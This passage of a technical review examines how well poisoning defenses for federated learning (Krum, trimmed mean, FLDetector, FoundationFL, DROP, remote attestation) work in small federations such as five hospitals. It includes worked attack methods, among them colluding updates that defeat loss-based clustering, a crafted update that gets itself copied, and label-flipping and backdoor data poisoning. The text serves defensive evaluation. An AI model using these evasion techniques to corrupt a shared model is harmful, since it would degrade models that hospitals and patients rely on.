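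These projects may not be typical. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 160 health studies, but its table of studies has no column for the number of sites. Participant counts are also scarce outside medicine. Khan and colleagues name Google's Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank, which predicts credit risk, as users of federated learning, but give no participant counts for any of them.

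### Who takes part in a round

In a cross-silo federation, every member is supposed to take part in every round. According to *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026), this often fails in practice because clients crash, lose their connection or take too long to train. A federation of phones can replace a missing client, but a small federation can't, because it has no spare members and the missing one may hold unique data.

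Losing one client can remove a small federation's protection. If one of five hospitals goes offline, four remain, and Krum's original proof no longer holds for even one attacker. In a federation of 50, losing one client makes almost no difference.

Stricker and colleagues also found that when a participant is missing and the clients' data is very uneven, evaluations often overestimate the model's performance. A false alarm that excluded the children's hospital from both training and evaluation could have the same effect, raising the model's measured accuracy even as it became less useful for children.

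Some federations may leave members out on purpose. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) describes a later competition, run by the FeTS organizers, that tested whether training on a selected subset of sites could save time. A server that selected a fifth of FeTS's 49 training sites would have only about ten updates to compare.

### A faulty site in FeTS

FeTS had at least one faulty client. The hospital listed as Site 48 had outlined tumors incorrectly in its training data. During training, the team could spot and correct only problems large enough to noticeably lower the model's overall score. It found Site 48's errors only after training had finished, by looking for sites where the shared model scored unusually low on local data.

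Pati and colleagues suggest that Site 48 did little harm because it had only 46 cases, 0.8% of those held by the clients that trained the model. In a federation of five equal hospitals, a site with the same fault would hold 20% of the data, a share 25 times as large. The fault would then be more likely to show in the overall score, though the score wouldn't identify the hospital responsible. Even for FeTS, Pati and colleagues say they don't know how much better the model would have been without the faulty data.

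A low local score doesn't prove that a site is faulty, since a hospital with unusual patients could also get one. In this case, the team found similar errors in a small sample of Site 48's scans.

Pati and colleagues list malicious updates among the threats to federated learning but don't report any in FeTS. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such federations are safe, because the team inspected scores by hand and had no automated check on the quality of sites' data. If the 49 sites were a random sample of similar hospitals, and the team would have noticed any attack, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such hospitals are malicious. If the team would have noticed only 40% of attacks, that limit rises to about 15%.

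### What 50 defense papers tested

Khan and colleagues surveyed the tests in 50 papers on defenses. They call the papers "top-tier" but don't explain how they chose them, so the percentages below may not hold for the whole field. They identify six common weaknesses, which they call pitfalls.

| Pitfall | How common |
|---|---|
| Easy datasets, above all the handwritten digits of MNIST | about 30% of papers |
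| Clients whose data all comes from the same distribution | about 50% |
| A slow training algorithm, which gives attackers more rounds | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
| No test in a cross-device federation | 76% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

The share of papers that used only MNIST is uncertain. It is about 30% according to the survey's abstract, but the survey's table lists six such papers, or 12%. The 30% may be MNIST's share of all the datasets used.

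None of the six pitfalls that Khan and colleagues describe concerns federations that are too small. They record whether each paper tested a cross-silo or a cross-device federation, but not how many clients it had. They recommend testing on a larger scale, which would help federations of phones but would not show whether a defense works for five hospitals.

They also retested three methods, including the trimmed mean and FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based on its past behavior. Most of these tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The tests on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is one writer, had 300 clients, 60 of them malicious.

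The choice of dataset had a large effect. An attack designed for the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by about 50% on CIFAR-10. In a test with slightly altered data, FLDetector caught every attacker on MNIST and none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of data among FEMNIST's writers, which spreads honest updates farther apart and makes malicious ones harder to detect. FLDetector failed on FEMNIST even with 300 clients.

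How the experimenter divides the data among clients also matters. Cao et al. and Dou et al. sorted clients into groups with similar data when they varied the number of clients. Another method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients differ in both the classes and the amount of data they hold. Khan et al. compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using the trimmed mean and the most uneven setting of each method.

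| Division of the data | No attack | Attack designed for the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar clients | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet | 86% | 59% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 9 points with groups of similar clients and by 27 points in the Dirichlet case, which has no such groups. A small federation is more like the Dirichlet case, because a hospital may have no close peer. The experiments with 20 or more clients, which found nearly constant detection rates, therefore divided the data in a fairly favorable way.

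Khan and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLDetector. Each malicious client sends an update about as far from the server's prediction as honest updates usually are. With 20 attackers among 100 clients on CIFAR-10, FLDetector missed 67% of the attackers and flagged 17% of the honest clients when the federation trained with FedAvg. On MNIST, it missed all the attackers.

Khan and colleagues' largest test simulated a cross-device federation of 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 participating per round. Attackers who made up 20% of the users did serious damage, but below 5% they had no effect even on plain averaging. Khan and colleagues consider 20% unrealistic, because the attacker would have to control more than 60,000 devices. In a federation of five companies, an attacker reaches 20% by compromising one. The 5% threshold doesn't apply everywhere, since an earlier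 study they cite found some damage on other datasets with only 0.01% of clients malicious.

### Matching cohorts, different federations

Several tests of defenses were not much larger than real hospital federations. They used between 10 and 32 updates per round, which is close to the size of EXAM.

| Test | Clients enrolled | Updates per round |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, CustodianFL | 10 | 10 |
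| Xhemrishi and colleagues, FedGT | 15 or 30 | 15 or 30 |
| Chen and colleagues, wrong guesses of f | 16 | 16 |
| Shejwalkar, DnC on CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 |
| Yan and colleagues, DeFL | 128 | 32 |
| Cao and colleagues, FLTrust on MNIST | 100 | 100 |

But sampling ten clients from a hundred each round differs from having a federation of ten, because a given attacker, or a given honest client with unusual data, takes part in about one round in ten instead of every round. Only the first three rows of the table list tests of a small federation in which every client takes part in every round, and none of those tests uses fewer than ten clients.

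### A test with three clients

*BRFID*, the paper on federated intrusion detection, describes a simulated federation of three clients, the same number as in the Hong Kong study, with one of them malicious. Each client trains 100 decision trees to recognize attacks in network traffic. The server pools the 300 trees and classifies each piece of traffic by their vote, rather than averaging parameters.

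The malicious client flips a share of its training labels, marking some attacks as harmless and some harmless traffic as attacks. Its own 100 trees become less accurate, but the pooled model hardly changes.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy of all 300 trees | Accuracy of the attacker's 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

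The pooled model is stable because 200 honest trees outvote 100 corrupted ones. The honest trees also rarely disagreed because the task was easy. With no corrupted trees, every client scored at least 99.89% on its own test data. If only one honest client had seen a certain kind of attack, its 100 trees could lose the vote. The result also does not apply to FedAvg, where one bad update can shift the average by any amount.

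The drop in the attacker's accuracy might help the server identify it, if the server had trusted test data to score each client with. *BRFID* proposes such a detector and suggests that it would flag the attacker once 40% of the labels were flipped, but does not implement it, set a threshold or measure false alarms. With 20% of labels flipped, the attacker still scored 99.82%, only slightly below the honest range. A backdoor might not lower the attacker's accuracy at all.

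The figure for 60% is also hard to reconcile with the attack as described. Flipping a random 60% of the labels is the same as reversing all of them and then restoring a random 40%. Since the attacker's trees were 97.65% accurate with 40% of labels flipped, they should have been about 2% accurate with 60% flipped, not 84%. The software may have flipped labels differently.

Even a perfect result in this test would be weak evidence about detection rates. If a detector flagged the one attacker and cleared both honest clients, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any detection rate above 5% and any false-alarm rate below 78%. The four levels of label flipping don't add four independent attackers, because they all use the same three clients. To estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, an experimenter would need up to about 100 runs, each with newly divided data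 and a newly chosen attacker. That would mean training 300 clients in all, as many as in three runs of a test with a hundred clients, so the computation required doesn't explain why such tests are rare.

### Contracts and known members

One reply to these concerns is that the members of a small federation are unlikely to attack it, because they know each other, have signed agreements and could be expelled or sued. FeTS relied largely on this kind of trust. Pati and colleagues describe a network of trusted sites that confirmed each other's identity through personal contact, and considered this sufficient when combined with encrypted connections and secure hardware.

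When the operator knows the members, an attacker can't join a hundred times under false names, and the operator can investigate an alarm by calling the hospital or asking for a sample of its data. The FeTS team, for example, obtained a sample from Site 48. With five members, the operator can investigate every alarm before excluding anyone. This makes false alarms less harmful, but it doesn't help with attackers the defense fails to flag.

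However, a contract mainly discourages deliberate attacks by the organization that signed it. *BRFID* gives the examples of an insider and of a supplier whose compromised software corrupts the training labels. Stricker and colleagues also mention software bugs and wrong settings, which can make an honest client send wrong results for many rounds. The mislabeled tumors at Site 48 came from a trusted member.

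If each client independently has a 2% chance of being compromised or faulty during a project, the expected share of bad clients is 2% in a federation of any size, but the risk of a serious problem varies greatly with size.

| Members | Chance of at least one bad client | Share of the federation it makes up | Chance that at least 20% of clients are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 5% | 0.06% |
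| 50 | 64% | 2% | about 1 in 20 million |

A large federation will probably contain a bad client, but that client will have little influence. In a federation of five or fewer, a single bad client would make up at least a fifth of the members, though there will probably be none. If contracts and security checks halve the risk per member, the chance of a bad client among five falls from 10% to 5%, but that client would still make up 20% of the federation.

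The very low risk for larger federations depends on members failing independently, which they may not do if they use the same software. In a survey of the FeTS training sites, 86% had used one of three programs to label their scans. A fault in one of these programs could corrupt many clients in the same way, and a defense that compares clients with each other would treat them as normal because they agree.

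## Evidence that can replace missing peers

Five hospitals are too few for a server to establish what a normal update looks like by comparing their updates. Waiting for a minimum number of updates doesn't help, because the additional updates come from the same five hospitals. Further evidence has to come from trusted records, updates the server adds itself, or each hospital's past behavior or hardware. Each source requires a new assumption about the server or the hospitals.

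### Testing each model on trusted data

FLTrust uses trusted data to check the direction of each update. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check how well each client's model performs. In every round, the server computes the loss (the average error) of each client's model on the trusted data. It then splits the losses into two groups by k-means clustering, starting from the lowest and highest values. The server averages only the models in the low-loss group and doesn't need a value for f.

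Kritharakis and colleagues claim that the method needs only two honest participants, the server and one client. Their argument covers a simplified version in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. On the trusted data, that model does at least as well as the average honest client's model, since the server would otherwise have picked an honest one. If the loss on the trusted data differs from the true loss f by at most δ for any model, then

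f(x_new) ≤ (average of f over the honest clients' models) + 2δ

This holds for any number of attackers, but it limits only the overall loss, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. It also doesn't cover the tested version, which averages a whole group of models.

The tests used ten clients with IID data. All ten took part in every round, and five attacked from round 15 of 50. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.0% without an attack and 64.9% to 65.5% when the attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates or added noise. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 98%. Multi-Krum did equally well on CIFAR-10 but fell to 50% on MNIST when the attackers flipped labels. With n = 10 and f = 5, Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance to only three neighbors, and if the five attackers flip labels in the same way, those neighbors can all be other attackers. Krum's original proof would require 13 clients for five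 attackers, so this failure is weak evidence about how Multi-Krum performs with one attacker among five clients.

The server had plenty of trusted data in these tests. For CIFAR-10, the split left the server about 5,000 images for scoring, as many as each client had for training and 50 times FLTrust's default.

Clustering also causes false alarms, because k-means always produces two groups, even if every client is honest. If honest losses vary symmetrically around their average, then on average half the clients end up in the high-loss group, whatever the cohort's size. This does little harm when all clients have similar data. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.3 points lower than with plain averaging. But in a federation of dissimilar hospitals, the server would lose data that no other member has.

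Suppose the trusted records cover only general patients. Models from hospitals A, B and C have losses of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the children's hospital E has a loss of 0.80. If D launches a crude attack and its model has a loss of 3.0, the server rejects D alone. If D attacks more carefully and its model has a loss of 0.60, the server rejects E and keeps D. The server also rejects E if nobody attacks.

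Two attackers can defeat the grouping by working together. If one sends a model with a loss of 10 and the other a model with a loss of 1.0, the first is alone in the high-loss group, and the server averages the second with the honest models. Kritharakis and colleagues rule this out by assuming that attackers act independently. They leave heterogeneous data to future work.

One suggestion for cases where no trusted dataset exists is to have a trusted client act as the server. A consortium could appoint one of its hospitals, but that hospital's patient data would then determine what counts as a good model.

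### Adding updates at the server

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes FoundationFL, in which the server adds synthetic updates to those it receives and then takes a median or trimmed mean of all the updates. The convergence proof assumes that the server generates the synthetic updates from clean data, but in the actual method they are copies of one client's update.

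To choose which update to copy, the server builds one vector from the largest value of each parameter across the updates and another from the smallest. It measures each update's distance to the nearer of the two vectors and copies the update with the greatest distance. By default, it makes n/2 copies.

If f of the n clients are attackers and the server adds m copies of one update, the attackers' share becomes f/(n + m) when that update is honest and (f + m)/(n + m) when it is malicious. For five clients, n/2 is 2.5, so the server has to round.

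| Copies added to five updates | Malicious share if the server copies an honest update | Malicious share if it copies the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 3 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

If one of five clients is malicious and the server adds three copies of that client's update, honest updates are no longer a majority. To keep an honest majority whichever update it copies, the server must add fewer than n − 2f copies, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers. With five clients, it can add two copies if there is one attacker and none if there are two.

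If the server makes two copies of C's update in the original five-hospital example and trims one value at each end, the trimmed mean is (1.04, 0.02), compared with (1.00, 0.03) without the copies. Either way, trimming suppresses the attacker and nearly all of the children's hospital's contribution.

An attacker who knows the other updates can craft its own update so that it gets copied. If D sends (−1.0, 2.0), its update has the smallest first value and ties for the largest second value. The update is therefore far from both the vector of largest values, (1.1, 2.0), and the vector of smallest values, (−1.0, −0.1), so it gets the highest score. The honest average is (1.03, 0.50). The trimmed mean is (1.00, 0.70) without synthetic updates and (0.20, 1.22) with two copies of D's update, which makes the error more than five times as large.

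Fang and colleagues' results are much better than this example. Their smallest federation had 20 clients, which trained a model to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities. Under a distributed backdoor attack, the trimmed mean had an error of 49% without synthetic updates and 24% with them. With 30 phone users, 6 of them malicious, the error under the Trim attack was 26% without synthetic updates and 8% with them, compared with 5% for FoundationFL without an attack. But the attacks in these comparisons predate FoundationFL and don't target how it chooses an update.

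There is also evidence that the server can choose badly. In a test on MNIST with 100 clients and 20 attackers, the attack designed for Krum raised the error from 8% to 91% when the server used only the chosen update. With a median or trimmed mean over all the updates, the error under attack was 7% or 5%, respectively. The copies contain no new information about honest clients, so they can't reduce the sample-noise effect. They make the cohort look more uniform, much as two hospitals from the same chain do.

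### Averaging over many rounds

A federation with few clients can still score each one over many rounds. Suppose a client's score in each round is a lasting difference h plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging the scores over T rounds leaves h unchanged but reduces the noise. The summed noise has variance Tσ², so the noise in the average has variance Tσ²/T² = σ²/T and standard deviation σ/√T. After 25 rounds, that standard deviation is σ/5.

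Averaging over rounds leaves h unchanged. A children's hospital that differs from the others by 1σ is unremarkable in one round, but after 25 rounds its average is five standard deviations from theirs. Averaging therefore makes the server more certain that the hospital is different, but doesn't show why.

How much history helps the earlier t-test depends on why honest updates differ. With five clients, the test detected an attacker with a 4σ shift in 40% of single rounds. If honest updates differ only by fresh noise in each round, averaging four rounds halves the noise and raises the detection rate above 90%. If lasting differences between honest hospitals account for half of the variance, the rate cannot exceed 68%, however many rounds the server averages. If they account for 90%, the limit is 44%. Unlimited rounds would reveal each hospital's lasting difference exactly, but the server would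 still have only four honest hospitals from which to estimate how much hospitals normally differ.

History is more useful if the server can compare a hospital's updates with that hospital's earlier ones. Subtracting the average of an earlier period cancels h, so a hospital compromised midway through training stands out even if its updates were always unusual. But a site that was faulty from the start, like Site 48 in FeTS, would have no normal period for comparison. A change caused by a new scanner could also look like an attack.

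Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose FLANDERS, a filter that predicts clients' models from earlier rounds. Like FLDetector, it flags clients whose models are far from the server's predictions, on the premise that honest training is more predictable than an attack. They checked this premise by following one honest and one malicious client for 50 rounds on MNIST. For all four attacks they tried, consecutive models from the honest client shared more information than consecutive models from the malicious one. However, a hospital that trains on the same wrong labels every round might be just as predictable as an honest one. FLANDERS was also designed for a different threat, in which the attacker picks new clients to corrupt in each round.

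### How many observations a test needs

Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculate how often a server must observe a client to detect a constant shift of length ‖b‖. The average of K observations has noise of σ/√K, so the shift is ‖b‖√K/σ standard deviations. For a false-alarm rate α and a detection rate 1 − β, this must be at least the sum of two cutoffs of the normal distribution, which gives

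K ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / ‖b‖²

For a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, the squared sum is 14.9. If a client takes part in each round with probability q, K observations take K/q rounds on average.

| Constant shift | Observations needed | Rounds if everyone takes part | Average rounds at 20% participation | Average rounds at 2% participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
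| 1σ | 15 | 15 | 75 | 750 |
| 0.5σ | 60 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |

The number of times a client takes part in T rounds also varies by chance, following a binomial distribution. In 20 rounds with 20% participation, 41% of clients would take part fewer than four times, too few to detect even a 2σ shift. Behfar and Mortier conclude that defenses based on client histories fail when participation is rare.

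This problem mainly affects phones. For five hospitals, the more serious problem is that the formula assumes the server already knows the honest average and σ. An honest hospital's lasting difference also affects the test in the same way as an attacker's shift. A hospital that differs by 1σ in the tested direction would have a 90% chance of triggering an alarm after 15 rounds.

Behfar and Mortier propose training several models at once, each on a separately drawn group of clients, and looking for a model that diverges from the rest. In simulations with 100 clients and three models, their detector had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.9 at 20% participation, compared with about 0.55 for their version of FLANDERS. The AUC is the chance that a malicious case gets a higher score than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

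Five hospitals can't supply three such groups unless the groups overlap heavily or have only one or two members each. Making the groups smaller doesn't make an attack stand out more, although Behfar and Mortier say that small groups should make detection easier because the divergence caused by an attack is inversely proportional to group size. In their formula, the ordinary divergence between honest groups grows by the same factor. With one or two hospitals per model, the model trained with the children's hospital could diverge as much as one trained with an attacker.

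### Reputation scores

DROP, the defense that Syros and colleagues propose, keeps a penalty score for each client. In each round, the server divides the updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It then updates the score π of each client:

- suspicious: π becomes π + p
- not suspicious: π becomes π − r, or 0 if that would be negative

The server sets both p and r. In the strict version, it leaves out any client with a positive score, and it can permanently ban clients whose scores pass a threshold.

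The scores can correct occasional mistakes. If p = r and flags are independent from round to round, a client that the server flags in 10% of rounds has a positive score in about 11% of rounds, while a client flagged in 30% has a positive score in about 43%. If a client is flagged more than half the time, its score keeps rising. This helps against an attacker who is usually in the smaller cluster but occasionally gains a majority by chance.

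But when the same five hospitals take part in every round, the same error can recur. In the original example, DROP's clustering first joins A, B and C, then adds D, which is closer to them than E is. This leaves E, the children's hospital, as the suspicious cluster. If the updates stay similar, E's score rises every round while the attacker's stays at zero, and the server may eventually ban E.

Syros and colleagues' smallest cohort had 25 clients, drawn from 50. They tested DROPlet, a version of DROP with only its clustering and scores, against backdoor attackers who made up 20% of the federation. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked in 0.1% of attempts when the malicious clients poisoned 2.5% of their data, but in 91% when they poisoned only 1.25%, about as often as with no defense. When attackers made up 40% of the federation and poisoned 2.5% of their data, DROPlet reduced the success rate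 to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.7% on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs.

Uneven data weakened DROPlet even in larger cohorts. On handwritten characters, with 50 clients per round and 1.25% poisoned data, the backdoor succeeded 1.5% of the time with IID data and 86% to 93% of the time with uneven data. Full DROP also trains a cleaned copy of the model on artificial examples, which requires a small clean dataset. It kept the backdoor's success rate between 2% and 17% in the same uneven settings, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy was about 11 points below DROPlet's even without an attack.

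### Checking how a client trained

Remote attestation lets a server verify what software ran on another machine. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, apply it to federated training in a system named Sentinel. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine shouldn't be able to alter. Each round has four steps:

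1. The server sends each client the model and a new random number, so that a client can't reuse an old report.
2. The client trains with a modified program that reports its main steps. A recorder in the protected part of the processor logs the order of these steps and the use of important variables, such as the training data, gradients and weights.
3. The recorder signs the log, the update and the random number with a key kept in the hardware.
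4. The server checks the signature and compares the log with the expected course of training. It accepts the update only if both checks succeed.

With Sentinel, the server checks each client separately, so the method would work with a single client. For the same reason, an honest children's hospital should pass however unusual its patients are. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with attacks that either redirected the program to a malicious training routine or replaced the finished update. No backdoor worked against Sentinel in their tests. On clothing images with uneven data, the redirection attack's backdoor worked in 99.5% of attempts against Krum, the rule the attack was designed to exploit, and in 49.5% against FLTrust.

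These attacks are the kind of tampering that Sentinel monitors, and the results don't include a false-alarm rate. On Raspberry Pi computers, attestation increased training time by about 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report. Each measurement covered one pass through no more than 256 examples, which is far less work than training on a hospital's archive of scans.

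Attestation can't show that the training data is accurate. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only before training starts, which prevents later changes but also preserves any errors already in it. Site 48 would have passed with its wrongly outlined tumors, and so would an insider who edited the records before they were locked. Zhang and colleagues also exclude attacks on the hardware and on the sensors that supply the data. This is a significant gap if the suspect is an employee with access to the hospital's machines.

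### Five hospitals and one suspect site

Suppose one of the five hospitals sends unusual updates throughout training. Someone may have tampered with its software, its labels may have been wrong from the start, or it may treat unusual patients. The table compares how the methods would handle each case and what they would require of the hospitals.

| Method | What the hospitals must provide | Tampered software | Wrong labels from the start | Honest but unusual patients |
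|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | Checked records from every kind of patient, or one hospital trusted to act as server | Caught if it clearly raises the loss | Caught if the records include the affected cases | Rejected unless the records include such patients |
| FoundationFL | Nothing extra | Suppressed, or amplified if the server copies the update | Same as for tampered software | Mostly suppressed |
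| History and reputation | Regular participation and an early period known to be honest | Caught if it starts midway | Looks like a lasting honest difference | Flagged with growing confidence |
| Attestation | Suitable processors, an identical training program and control of physical access | Caught | Missed | Accepted |

FoundationFL is the easiest to adopt, but it doesn't help the consortium find out what is wrong. The first three methods also require the server to see each hospital's update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

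Attestation and checked records complement each other best. If the suspect hospital fails attestation, the consortium can investigate its software. If it passes, the main remaining explanations are wrong labels and unusual patients. A longer history or more copies of existing updates can't distinguish between these, but specialists from another hospital could review a random sample of the suspect's records, on site if the records can't leave the building. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 20 records will include at least one error 99% of the time. Honest hospitals also make mistakes, so an error doesn't prove an attack, and the reviewers should check a similar sample from each of the other four hospitals for comparison.

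A careful data-poisoning attack would be much harder to find this way. If an insider has altered only 1.25% of the records, the lowest rate that Syros and colleagues tested, a sample of 20 has a 22% chance of including an altered record. The reviewers would need 184 records for a 90% chance, and they would also have to recognize the altered record.
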